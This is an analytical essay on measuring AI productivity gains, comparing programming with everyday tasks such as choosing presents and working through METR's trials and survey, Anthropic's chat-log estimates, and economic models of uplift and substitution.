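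This is less reassuring than it sounds, because sponsorship was random and so the promoted books were no worse than the others on average. A real seller would promote whatever earned it the most. The readers were also choosing for themselves and could tell from a description whether a thriller appealed to them. Someone buying for an uncle knows less about what the reader would like and is probably easier to steer, though nobody seems to have tested this. The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when its operator tells it to persuade, but not how often operators do so.

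Sellers can also manipulate agents that buy on their own. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a test from November 2026 in which nine models made 6,156 shopping trips for six kinds of Christmas present. In about half of them, one of the ten listings was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating and a price no more than about a quarter of the others'. The models bought it 37% of the time, although Claude Opus never did in 360 attempts. They bought the fake on 53% of trips when asked for the best value, compared with 19% when given no preference. Without the fake, the models chose the highest-rated listing 78% of the time, which is reasonable when choosing between otherwise similar candles but means that most shoppers would end up with the same one.

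## Whether programming really gains more, and why

It seems obvious that AI should speed up programming more than choosing a present, but the published estimates don't clearly agree. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a paper in the journal *Science*, used a classifier to spot AI-written Python functions in the work of 160,097 developers, and found only a small rise in output. Anthropic (2026) used Claude's own time estimates for conversations from November 2025. It gives separate results for software development and "personal life management", and both look very large beside the other estimates:

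| Task | Result with AI | Source and method | Period | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 19% more time | METR, randomised trial | February–June 2025 | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Programming | 4% or 18% less time | METR, randomised trial | From August 2025 | Various, including coding agents |
| Programming | 180% more commits, 30% more releases | *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched comparison | 2022–2026 | Autocomplete and agents, added together |
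| Programming | 3.6% more code contributed | *Who is using AI to code?*, classifier | Published January 2026 | Any |
| Technical work | 3 times as fast | METR, survey | February–April 2026 | Mixed; half used Claude Code |
| Software development | 3.3 hours down to about 15 minutes | Anthropic, Claude's estimates | November 2025 | Claude |
| Personal life management | 1.8 hours down to about 15 minutes | Anthropic, Claude's estimates | November 2025 | Claude |
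| Productive tasks online at home | 76% to 176% "scaled" efficiency gain | Blank and colleagues, model of browsing records | 2021–2024 | ChatGPT on home computers |
| Comparing SUVs | 3.4 minutes down to 1.6 | Spatharioti and colleagues, randomised trial | Spring 2023 | Search tool built on GPT-3.5 |
| Choosing an event | 2.75 minutes up to 3.57 | Allu and Kagan, randomised trial | Published 2026 | Chatbot limited to one catalogue |

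The results of METR's first trial and the household study by Blank and colleagues can't be compared directly. METR timed programmers at work and found that they were slower with AI. The household study's percentages seem to suggest that AI made people at home about twice as efficient, but they come from a model of browsing time and can't be read as speedups.

The people studied also differed. METR's developers were experts on projects they had known for years, whereas Blank and colleagues suggest that gains are larger at home partly because people are often novices at what they do there. Their method also measures the effect on households whose earlier browsing overlapped most with what ChatGPT can do, and these probably gained more than average. The households had older models than METR's developers did, so better tools can't explain the reversal. Someone choosing a present for a close friend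 is arguably more like METR's developers than like a novice fixing a leaking tap, because they already know a great deal that the AI doesn't.

Speedup factors for programming alone range from 0.84 in METR's first trial to about 13 in Anthropic's data. That range is much wider than the gap between programming and personal tasks in Anthropic's own figures, so if two tasks were measured in different studies, the difference in their speedups mostly reflects differences between the studies.

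### The gap today

Anthropic's is the only source in the table that measures both kinds of task in the same way. Its figures favour programming, with a factor of about 13 against 7. But Claude also judged that it had succeeded less often on software, and a failed attempt doesn't save the whole task. The last two rows below show what happens if people redo every failure by hand:

| | Software development | Personal life management |
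|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 198 minutes | 108 minutes |
| Time with Claude | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Speedup factor if every attempt succeeds | 13 | 7 |
| Success rate, as judged by Claude | 61% | 78% |
| Average time, including redone failures | 92 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Speedup factor, including redone failures | 2.1 | 2.8 |

This assumption reverses the order, but it understates the gain from programming, since a program that half works usually saves some of the effort. The two factors would also be equal if Claude's success rate on software rose from 61% to about 72%, and models have improved since November 2025. The 78% for personal tasks is hard to trust because Claude judged success from the conversation alone, and a conversation about a gift normally ends before the recipient has opened it.

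The time estimates are uncertain as well. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times of 1,000 software tasks. Claude's estimates ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), but they were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. The true difference in length between software and personal requests may therefore be larger than the table shows, though Anthropic reports no similar check for personal tasks.

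Programming probably gains more today, at least for the jobs people choose to hand to a coding agent. AI could plausibly speed those up by a factor of 3 or more, while timed trials of consumer choices gave factors between 0.77 and 2.1, though with weaker tools than people have now. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* describes software as by far the most advanced application of generative AI, and warns that its estimates may not carry over to other fields.

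### Results that a computer can check

Automatic tests help both in training an AI model to code and in using it. During training, an AI developer can have the model attempt the same coding task many times, test each attempt, and adjust the model to produce more of what passed, without anyone reading the code. Programmers who use the model can also run tests, which is much faster than inspecting every line. A company training a model to choose gifts in this way would have to wait until each gift was given to score the attempt.

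Test results and human judgement can differ a lot even within programming. *APEX Benchmarks*, a page of scores from Mercor, which makes training data and tests for AI models, lists two results for Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. The model solved 98.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub problems where automatic tests decide whether a fix works. It scored 54.6% on FrontierCode, a set of 150 real tasks also graded on whether the change stays within scope, follows the project's conventions and is fit to merge.

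FrontierCode may have harder problems, and models may have seen some of SWE-bench's public problems in training. When Mercor added 50 new tasks to SWE-bench, another Claude model, Fable 5, scored 78.7% on the extended version and 95.9% on the original. So the difference between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer probably explains only part of the gap between 98.2% and 54.6%.

Shopping is a counterexample, because models did badly on parts of it that are very easy to check. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tested ten models on 400 consumer tasks at the end of November 2025. The best score was 70.1% for food but only 45.4% for shopping. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the shopping tasks had an extra penalty. A model gained a point for a claim that its web sources supported and lost one for a claim that they didn't. No model scored above 23% for prices or 15% for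 product links, and Gemini 3 Pro scored −54% for links.

For a model to become good at something, developers have to decide to train for it, even when the results are easy to check. A computer can detect a broken link in a second, but links were not among the first things models got right.

### Developers put coding first

In a 2025 essay, *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding*, Paleka argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Better coding agents help a company build its next model sooner, whereas a better shopping assistant can wait unless it helps the company raise or earn money. On this view, coding agents were the only competent agents available in 2025 because the industry was too small to have many priorities.

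Paleka expects other work to catch up rather abruptly once AI research is automated. Until then, perhaps for a year or two, public models would perform well below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research because the most talented people would be working on something else. If that is right, some of the gap between programming and choosing presents is due to neglect and could close quickly.

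Usage figures fit this argument but don't prove it. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up 34% of conversations on Claude's website and app and 46% of the traffic from Anthropic's business customers. AI developers therefore had a commercial as well as a strategic reason to improve their models' coding. They may also have chosen coding because it is easy to test, which would make the first two causes hard to separate.

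Companies have also put real effort into products for other people. In the April 2025 discussion *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought that AI companies were doing just enough on products to keep investors interested while they pursued much more general systems. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, agreed about the companies' aims, but thought they had been forced into far more product work than they had hoped to do.

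The evidence from 2026 favours Narayanan on this point, because it is hard to argue that AI developers still neglect everything except programming. Meta, Amazon and Perplexity have built shopping tools, and models have become good at office work. In Mercor's tests of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, the best model scored 84.2%, compared with 67.6% for the best model in Mercor's software engineering test. The tests differ in difficulty, so these scores don't show that models are better at banking than at code.

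More attention from developers would probably fix the invented prices and broken links. It would improve the choice of gift less, because developers would still lack a quick, reliable way to tell whether the model had chosen well.

### The cost of a mistake

Narayanan thinks the consequences of errors explain many of the differences between agents that work and agents that don't. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, more useful than a web agent for shopping, because writing a report involves no action with serious consequences in the real world. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but someone who receives the wrong gift from a shopping agent has to return it, and the replacement may arrive after the birthday.

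Suppose choosing and buying a present takes 20 minutes without AI and 10 minutes with an agent that buys it. If the agent buys the wrong thing, returning and replacing it takes another hour, so the giver loses time on average if more than one purchase in six goes wrong. An agent fixing bugs might also get one in six wrong, but if tests catch each faulty fix and the agent corrects it in five minutes, the errors add less than a minute per bug on average.

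By that standard, AI agents in late 2026 aren't always good enough. Meta's Muse missed the deadline for three of its five presents, and some models readily bought obvious fakes.

Mistakes in software can also be very expensive if nobody catches them before release, but programmers can usually let an agent try something on a copy of the code and throw the result away. Shoppers can get a similar safeguard by approving each purchase themselves, and half the AI shoppers in Zeta's survey would let AI buy presents on that condition. They can then reject a poor suggestion in a few seconds. The risk of expensive mistakes is therefore a good explanation for why people don't hand over the whole job, but a weaker one for why AI doesn't help more with finding ideas.

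### What the giver knows and the model doesn't

A model can't use what nobody has told it, such as which brand of beer the Czech runner drinks. The giver can add such facts, but typing them takes time, and people often don't realise a fact matters until they see a bad suggestion.

Users can leave even ordinary expectations unstated. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* started with simple requests, and models often left out the price or a link because nobody had asked for them. The researchers then added a few lines to every request stating what the user wanted. The benchmark's gift tasks also describe the giver and the recipient. Its gift scores therefore measure how well a model does after somebody has done part of the giver's work.

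One of the published tasks comes from a man in Halifax, Canada, who wants to help his little brother replace a broken computer so they can keep playing a particular game together. The researchers grade the answer on nine points, including the price, the storage and the power of the graphics card. They don't grade whether the brother would be pleased, probably because they had no way to find out. Models still scored lowest on shopping, so not knowing the recipient can't be the only problem.

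Programming also depends on private knowledge. In *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience describes what agents don't know about a company's software. Three earlier attempts to change part of it may have gone badly wrong, or another team may have strong views on how to do things. Product decisions made in a meeting may never be recorded in the code. The post adds that people usually tell an agent what a program should do but forget to say how fast or accessible it should be. These qualities often involve trade-offs that a test can't settle. Writing everything down would take millions of words and still leave things out.

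This is a good objection, and it fits the results of METR's first trial, where developers slowed down more on the kinds of job they knew best. But software projects leave much more in writing than most friendships do. An agent can read the code and the record of past changes, and a failing test may reveal a requirement that nobody mentioned. The same post suggests that future agents could also read a company's internal messages. A personal assistant could similarly read years of messages between two friends, if both were comfortable with that.

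### Little time to save

Using AI takes some time whatever the task, and a short task leaves less room for it. If a task takes T minutes without AI, then

speedup factor = T ÷ (p + w + r)

where p is the time spent prompting and checking, w is the time spent waiting for the AI, and r is the time spent on steps that the person still does alone. Consider a present that takes 20 minutes to choose, with 10 minutes of prompting and checking:

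- With a perfect model that answers instantly and leaves nothing else to do, the factor is 20 ÷ 10 = 2.
- With two minutes of waiting, it is 20 ÷ 12 = 1.67.
- If the giver also spends four minutes deciding and paying, it is 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25.

A better model can't raise the factor above 2 unless it also lets the giver prompt or check less. In the last case, doubling the model's speed would raise the factor only from 1.25 to 1.33, while halving the time spent prompting and checking would raise it to 1.82. A three-hour programming job with the same 10 minutes of prompting and checking could reach a factor of 18.

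Anthropic's comparison fits this explanation. People spent about 15 minutes with Claude on both kinds of request, so the 13-fold and 7-fold speedups differ only because of how long the work would have taken without it. The pattern also appears in Anthropic's earlier estimates, in which the median conversation saved 84% of the time but checking diagnostic images saved only 20%, probably because experts already do it quickly.

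Some short tasks still speed up a lot. Blank and colleagues think one question to ChatGPT can replace 15 to 30 minutes of comparing products or looking up a health symptom, but they didn't time these examples. The SUV comparison did get about twice as fast with AI, though it took less than four minutes without AI and people did little checking.

Givers can also spread the effort of describing their family over several presents. Someone buying 20 presents, at 20 minutes each, needs 400 minutes without AI. If describing the family and choosing the first present takes 10 minutes with AI, and each later present takes three, the total falls to 67 minutes, which is about six times faster. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, since each person has different tastes and the giver still has to check every suggestion.

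Long tasks have a higher ceiling, but they don't always get near it, as METR's first trial showed.

### Will skill at coding carry over?

If models can learn general skills from code and use them elsewhere, AI's help with everyday tasks could catch up without much training on those tasks. This was one of the main disagreements between Cotra and Narayanan. Cotra thought it could well happen, because companies can train a model on huge numbers of tasks in code, games and simulations, and the model may then need far less experience of anything else. In Cotra's illustration, ten million attempts at video games might cut the number of real-world examples needed to learn legal work from ten million to 10,000.

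Narayanan thought that agents would have to learn many unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while an agent is still making mistakes. The need for real-world experience would therefore limit how fast AI improves at such tasks, even if it improved very quickly at code.

They also disagreed about why agents were unreliable. Cotra suspected that models lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If those reached human level, reliability could improve on many tasks at once. Narayanan treats reliability as something to measure separately from capability, and expected it to improve slowly, though he accepted that it could improve faster. Noticing mistakes without help matters a great deal in shopping, because an agent that orders the wrong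 teapot still gets a normal confirmation email, while a coding agent often gets an error message when it goes wrong.

Narayanan gave an example of context that models can miss. He plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first, so he wins every time. When he asked why he was so good at the game, a model replied that he must be good at reading robot minds. The reply didn't account for the fact that players normally move at the same time, while people in a chat take turns. Cotra wondered whether stronger reasoning could make up for such gaps. Narayanan doubted it, but said experimental evidence could change his mind.

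Paleka takes a middle position. He expects training on tasks with clear rewards to start helping with some tasks that developers don't train for, but not to improve everything at once as earlier training did. He thinks the abilities still missing are too specialised and too unrelated to each other for that.

Cotra and Narayanan did agree on some evidence that would count. Cotra asked about an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell because it checked everything three times. Narayanan said that would be very convincing, since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He also said it would be a big shift if, in 2025 or 2026, a general assistant that could send emails and book flights worked well enough for people to want it.

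Muse doesn't clearly pass that test, because it had trouble at the checkout. Amazon also blocked it, which supports Narayanan's view that the outside world can slow AI down, since a model can't get past a block by learning more from code. But Muse is only one product, and a few journalists' purchases can't show how well the best agents shop.

It is hard to tell whether the wide range of Mercor's results supports Cotra. Besides scoring well on banking and consulting, models reached 76.3% on preparing tax returns. They did worse on IT support (61.5%), where they also had to decide when to ask for approval, and much worse on a large set of legal tasks (27.4%). But Mercor also sells more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks in over 30 fields, so a model that does well on tax returns may have been trained directly on that kind of work. Cotra pointed out in 2025 that nobody can tell whether a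 skill has transferred without knowing what the model was trained on.

A better test would train a model on code and simulations but not on shopping, then count how many real purchases it needed before it bought gifts as reliably as a person. Only the companies that train the models could easily run this test.

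## Combining unequal speedups into one figure

Suppose AI makes people 4 times faster at coding and 1.25 times faster at choosing presents. Someone who used to spend 8 hours on coding and 2 on presents now needs 2 hours for coding and 1.6 for presents. The total falls from 10 hours to 3.6, an overall speedup of 2.78 times. Someone who used to spend 2 hours on coding and 8 on presents now needs half an hour for coding and 6.4 hours for presents, a speedup of only 1.45 times. The overall speedups differ only because the two people divide their time differently.

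Weighting the two factors by the hours spent before AI would again give too high an average, 3.45 for the first person. The average is correct only if the weights are shares of the time spent with AI (56% coding and 44% presents).

Both calculations assume that people keep doing exactly the same tasks. But the first person now has 6.4 hours to spare, and coding takes much less time than it did. They will probably do more of it, which makes it unclear which set of tasks to time.

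### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR's three kinds of uplift are three answers to that problem. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the mathematics:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same tasks would take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
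- Uplift in value is the value of what a person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced without it in the same number of hours.

METR gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so the day produces four documents and eight pull requests.

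| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| New tasks: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 | 8 | 50% |

The uplift in value depends on how the work is valued. METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root, so a day that produces many of one and none of the other is worth nothing. The old day scores √16 = 4 and the new day √32 ≈ 5.66, an uplift of about 41%.

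The value figure must lie between the other two. With AI, the engineer could finish the old tasks in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of each, which would raise value by 33%. The engineer chose a different mix, so that mix must be at least as good, and the uplift is at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer would need 12 hours to write four documents and eight pull requests. Six of each would take just as long and score 6 instead of 5.66. Twelve hours without AI are therefore worth more than eight hours with it, so the uplift in value must be below 50%.

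The three figures differ more as the speedup grows. In METR's more extreme example, a document takes an hour with or without AI, while the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one. The engineer used to write 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now writes 4 of each. The engineer's uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

Economists see this pattern when they measure changes in the cost of living, and METR traces the inequalities to work by Konüs in 1924. If bread becomes much cheaper, pricing last year's shopping basket understates the benefit, because people will buy more bread. Pricing this year's basket overstates it, because people would have bought less bread at the old price.

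### When the order can fail

The argument depends on engineers knowing how much AI speeds up each task and dividing their time to get the most value. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

A mistake like that can reverse the order. Suppose the engineer believes AI speeds up pull requests, but the true factor is 0.84. The engineer switches to spending two hours on documents and six on pull requests, and finishes two documents and about five pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is then 0.91, uplift on new tasks is 0.88, and uplift in value is 0.79, the lowest of the three.

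METR gives other reasons why the order might not hold. People may use AI on a task today because they expect to get better at it, and employers struggle to give workers a reason to maximise their productivity.

Cunningham and Whitfill's proof also assumes that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. That is reasonable for an engineer's output but not for presents, since a second present from the same person is unlikely to double the recipient's pleasure, which has no natural unit anyway. For such cases they define uplift in value as the time it would take to reach the same level of value without AI, compared with the time it takes with AI. This works for anything a person can rank as better or worse. The answer may depend on whether "the same level" means the level before AI or after it, though both give the same answer when doubling the work doubles the value.

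### How easily one task can replace another

To calculate the uplift in value, one needs to know how people trade one task against another. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula that handles this with a single number, the elasticity of substitution. If s is a task's time share before AI, b its speedup factor and e the elasticity, then

output with AI ÷ output without AI = ((1 − s) + s × b^(e−1))^(1/(e−1))

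With e = 0, the person needs the tasks in fixed proportions, as when every feature needs one review. With e = 1, the person keeps spending the same share of time on each task. With e above 1, they move time towards the task that AI has sped up. The formula is undefined at e = 1 because its exponent would require dividing by zero, but the result approaches b^s as e approaches 1.

For a fivefold speedup on 10% of someone's time, it gives:

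| Elasticity | Calculation | Gain in output | Time share of the faster task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 5) | 8.7% | 2% |
| 0.5 | (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ √5)^(−2) | 12.0% | 5% |
| 1 | 5^0.1 | 17.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 | 40.0% | 36% |

The last column suggests estimating the elasticity by comparing how people divided their time before and after they had AI. It also shows why it matters when the time share is measured. If the 10% is the share after AI, Cunningham's results fall as the elasticity rises, from 40% at 0 to 8.7% at 2, instead of rising. Take someone who works ten hours with AI, one of them on the faster task. Without AI, the work done in that hour would have taken five. At an elasticity of 0, they would have done the same work anyway, in 14 hours instead of 10. At an elasticity of 2, they do much of that work only because AI made it quick.

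The formula extends to several faster tasks by adding a term for each. For the two people at the start of this section, the overall factors are:

| Elasticity | 8 hours coding, 2 on presents | 2 hours coding, 8 on presents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.78 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 1.80 |

The time shares matter much more than the elasticity here. The first row or two are probably the most realistic for coding and gifts, because fixing another bug is no substitute for choosing a gift.

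Economists disagree about the elasticity for work in general. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up tasks that are substitutes for other work, which means an elasticity above 1. Both could be right, because they have different tasks in mind and the elasticity is likely to be higher for narrower tasks. An economy can't easily replace nursing with accounting, but a researcher can easily make one more chart instead of reading one more paper.

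### Bottlenecks and Hulten's theorem

At an elasticity of 0, the formula becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ b), known as Amdahl's law. However fast the improved task becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − s). If AI did 10% of someone's work instantly, they would finish all of it only 1.11 times as fast, because the other 90% would take as long as before.

The bottleneck can also move. For the person with eight hours of coding, a coding speedup of 20 instead of 4 would cut the total to two hours. Choosing presents would take 1.6 of those hours, or four-fifths of the time, up from a fifth before AI. Doubling the coding speed again would then raise the overall speedup from 5 to 5.6, while doubling the speed of choosing presents would raise it to 8.3.

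A higher elasticity of substitution between tasks raises the limit. At 0.5, infinitely fast help with 10% of the work would raise output by 23% instead of 11%, and at 1 or above there is no limit. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still has to travel to each house. The inspector might use the saved time to write more detailed reports, which would have some value but couldn't replace a visit.

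When the speedup is small, the elasticity hardly matters. Cunningham calculates that speeding up tasks that take half of someone's time by a factor of 1.1 raises output by 4.8% to 5.0% for any elasticity from 0 to 2. This is an example of Hulten's theorem, which economists use to add up improvements across an economy. Under the theorem, a small improvement in one activity raises total output by the size of the improvement times that activity's share of the total.

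To handle a large speedup, such as a fivefold one, one can split it into many tiny speedups and apply the theorem to each. If the task's share stays at 10% throughout, the steps add up to 0.1 × ln 5 = 0.161 in logs, which is a gain of 17.5%, the same as the formula gives at an elasticity of 1. Each step adds less than the one before if the share shrinks along the way, as it does when the elasticity is below 1, and more if the share grows. Applying the theorem to a large speedup with fixed shares therefore assumes an elasticity of 1.

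The error is small in one scenario from Korinek and colleagues, in which AI cuts costs by about a third on 12% of the economy's work by 2030. Hulten's theorem gives a productivity gain of 3.2%, while their exact solution gives 2.9%. The error would be much larger with a fivefold speedup, as the range from 8.7% to 40% shows.

### Tasks that people do only because they are cheap

Cunningham compares some of AI's effects to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. People who would have bought the Toyota now buy the Cadillac, but its extra value to them may be much less than the old difference in price. METR therefore calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time saved suggests.

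An aunt might use a coding agent to make a small computer game for her nephew's birthday, with him as the hero. If this takes one hour and writing the game herself would have taken 40, the speedup factor is 40. But without AI she would have spent an hour buying him a present instead, so the value of the game is only its advantage over that present.

Say she has ten free hours that week and spends the other nine on things AI doesn't affect. Each hour produces something worth $50 to her, including the hour spent buying a present, and the game is worth $65.

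- Her old tasks take ten hours with or without AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.
- The value of her week rises from $500 to $515, an uplift of 1.03.
- Her new tasks would have taken 49 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 4.9.

Her earlier choices also limit how much the game can be worth. She didn't make one when it took 40 hours, so its advantage over a bought present must be worth less to her than the 39 extra hours. If an older tool could have cut the work to six hours and she still bought a present, the advantage is worth less than five hours. Cunningham and Whitfill apply the same reasoning to themselves. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once the model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. Earlier tools had already made such apps much easier to build, but not easy enough to be worthwhile, which suggests that the apps were never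 worth much.

With several games, one can add up the value of each. Suppose the aunt would make one game a year if it took ten hours, a second if it took four, and three more if they took two hours each. At one hour per game, she makes all five. The first is worth nine hours more than it takes her, the second three, and the others one each, for a total of 15 hours. Measuring by new tasks would give 39 hours per game, or 195 in total, while measuring by old tasks would give zero. Economists call the correct figure of 15 hours the area under the demand curve, and Cunningham recommends this method over a fixed elasticity when time savings are large.

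He also gives a more extreme example, in which someone invents a way to turn lead into gold and the price of gold falls by 99%. A person who never bought gold seems to gain nothing, judging by their old spending. But suppose they now spend 1% of their income on gold objects. Those objects would once have cost their entire income, so they seem about twice as rich, judging by their new spending. The real gain is probably close to zero, because steel and bronze served them well enough before.

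Some tasks that people do only because AI makes them faster are valuable. The aunt's first game might have been worth 30 hours to her, and she still wouldn't have made it if it took 40. The time saved would be the same if the game were barely better than a gift card, so it doesn't show how much the game was worth. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that many new AI tasks are only slightly better than the alternative. They think this partly explains why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

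### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical work about both speed and value to try to measure the gap between the two. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), and the rest included software engineers (87), researchers (71), and founders or managers (48). The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2.

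One would expect that order if people answered the speed question about their new tasks. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long, although the website may matter little to the academic's research. METR had expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

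The gap between the speed and value answers may look smaller than it is because the questions are easy to misread. Some respondents may have answered the speed question about their old tasks, which would lower the speed figure. Others may have given a speed when METR asked about value, which would raise the value figure. The survey therefore doesn't give a reliable figure for uplift on old tasks. If the value answers are right, that uplift should be no higher than 1.4 to 2, so someone who plans to keep doing the same job in the same way shouldn't expect a factor of 3.

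Respondents weren't entirely consistent about value either. They estimated how long they would have needed without AI to produce equally valuable work, and separately what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI in the same time. Someone who needs two months without AI to match one month with it should put the fraction at a half, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably.

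When METR also asked about other dates, the median respondent put the value factor at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The rise is plausible given how much the tools improved, but all three figures are respondents' guesses.

There are signs that the answers are too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest value figures of any group, and METR tentatively attributes this to their knowing how badly people misjudge these gains. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed a factor of 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. It doubted two others and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspects that this person gained more in speed or quantity than in value.

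The sample wasn't representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many of the other respondents were METR's own staff and their contacts. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, a result that doesn't depend on guessing a speedup. This suggests that people find the tools valuable, but it can't confirm a factor of 2, because the sacrifice was hypothetical and an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer.

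### Anthropic's estimate from chat logs

The same problems arise in estimates for a whole economy. In November 2025, Anthropic used its sample of 100,000 chats to calculate what AI could do for US labour productivity, the output per hour of work. Claude's estimates put the average task at about 90 minutes without AI and the time saved at about 80%. Anthropic then combined the tasks in four steps:

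1. It took the tasks that make up each occupation from O*NET, a US government database, and had Claude estimate how much working time each one takes. Programmers, for example, spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.
2. For every task that appeared in the chats, it took the logarithm of the speedup factor. Tasks that didn't appear counted as no gain.
3. It weighted each task by its time share and by the occupation's share of all US wages, and added up the results.
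4. It spread the total over ten years, on the assumption that everyone would be using AI by the end.

The combined estimate was an extra 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, which would roughly double the recent rate. Software developers accounted for 19% of the extra growth. The calculation assumes that models stay as they were in 2025, so Anthropic doesn't present the estimate as a forecast.

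METR simplifies the calculation to 0.11 × ln 5, a total gain of roughly 17%, because Claude helps with about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and makes them five times as fast. This applies Hulten's theorem to a large speedup, so it assumes an elasticity of 1.

METR thinks the result is probably too high, even though weights based on people's old tasks might be expected to make it too low. The reason is that an O*NET task is really a group of tasks. For example, one O*NET task covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Suppose an office worker used to spend four hours a week on such documents, including half an hour on routine summaries. AI makes the summaries five times faster to write and doesn't help with the rest. The chat logs contain only the summaries, so the method applies the factor of 5 to all four hours and gives a saving of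 3.2 hours, when the true saving on the old work is 24 minutes.

How the worker divides their time wouldn't reveal the error. If the worker fills the 24 minutes with extra summaries, documents still take four hours a week, just as an elasticity of 1 predicts. METR points out that with enough switching of this kind, the logs could show a speedup of any size with almost no gain in value. The same would be true of presents if researchers applied the time saved on brainstorming to everything a giver does.

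### Later estimates from Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) revised the calculation in January, using a million chats and a million requests that businesses sent to its models through their own software. It made two changes. One was to multiply each task's gain, in logarithms, by how often Claude succeeded at it. The other was to try different elasticities between the tasks in an occupation. In percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, the results were:

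| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before allowing for failures | 0.7–0.9 | 1.8 | 2.2–2.6 |
| After allowing for failures | 0.6–0.8 | 1.0–1.2 | not given |

The estimate therefore falls by more than half if tasks are poor substitutes for one another and Claude sometimes fails. Allowing for failures also nearly removes the difference between the speedups for programming and personal tasks in Anthropic's data. Multiplying the logarithm of each speedup by Claude's success rate lowers the factor from about 13 to 4.8 for programming and from about 7 to 4.7 for personal tasks. Assuming that people redo every failed task by hand would lower the factors further. The milder correction makes sense if Claude usually completes part of a task.

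The 1.8 in the middle column does not independently confirm the first estimate. A larger sample contains more rare tasks, so Anthropic had to set a minimum number of chats for a task to count, and it chose 200 because that reproduced the earlier result. Counting every task with at least 15 chats would have given about 5 percentage points a year. METR's objection also still applies, because Anthropic varied the elasticity between O*NET tasks but still treated all the work within each task as equally sped up.

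By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully show how people use AI, since much of the work had moved to long-running agents. The report gave no new figure for the economy, but in its survey of about 9,700 fairly regular Claude users, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. The 82% figure suggests that most of these people are taking on tasks they would not otherwise have done, which is when the three kinds of uplift differ most.

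The September 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, published through the Anthropic Institute, avoids some of these problems. It counts each performance of a task separately, so AI can speed up some contract reviews but not others. It also uses much smaller speedups, based on field trials and evidence from leading firms. Its scenarios start from a logarithmic gain of 0.30 to 0.45 (a factor of about 1.35 to 1.57), roughly a quarter of the 1.6 (a factor of 5) from the chat logs.

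For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks and that people use it for about 10% of the work within them, or 1.4% of all work. Multiplying by a gain of 0.35 gives about 0.5%. If people used AI every time they did one of those tasks, the result would be about 5%, still far below the 17% from the chat logs. Most of the remaining difference is due to the smaller speedup, which is easier to believe because it isn't based only on tasks that people chose to bring to a chatbot.

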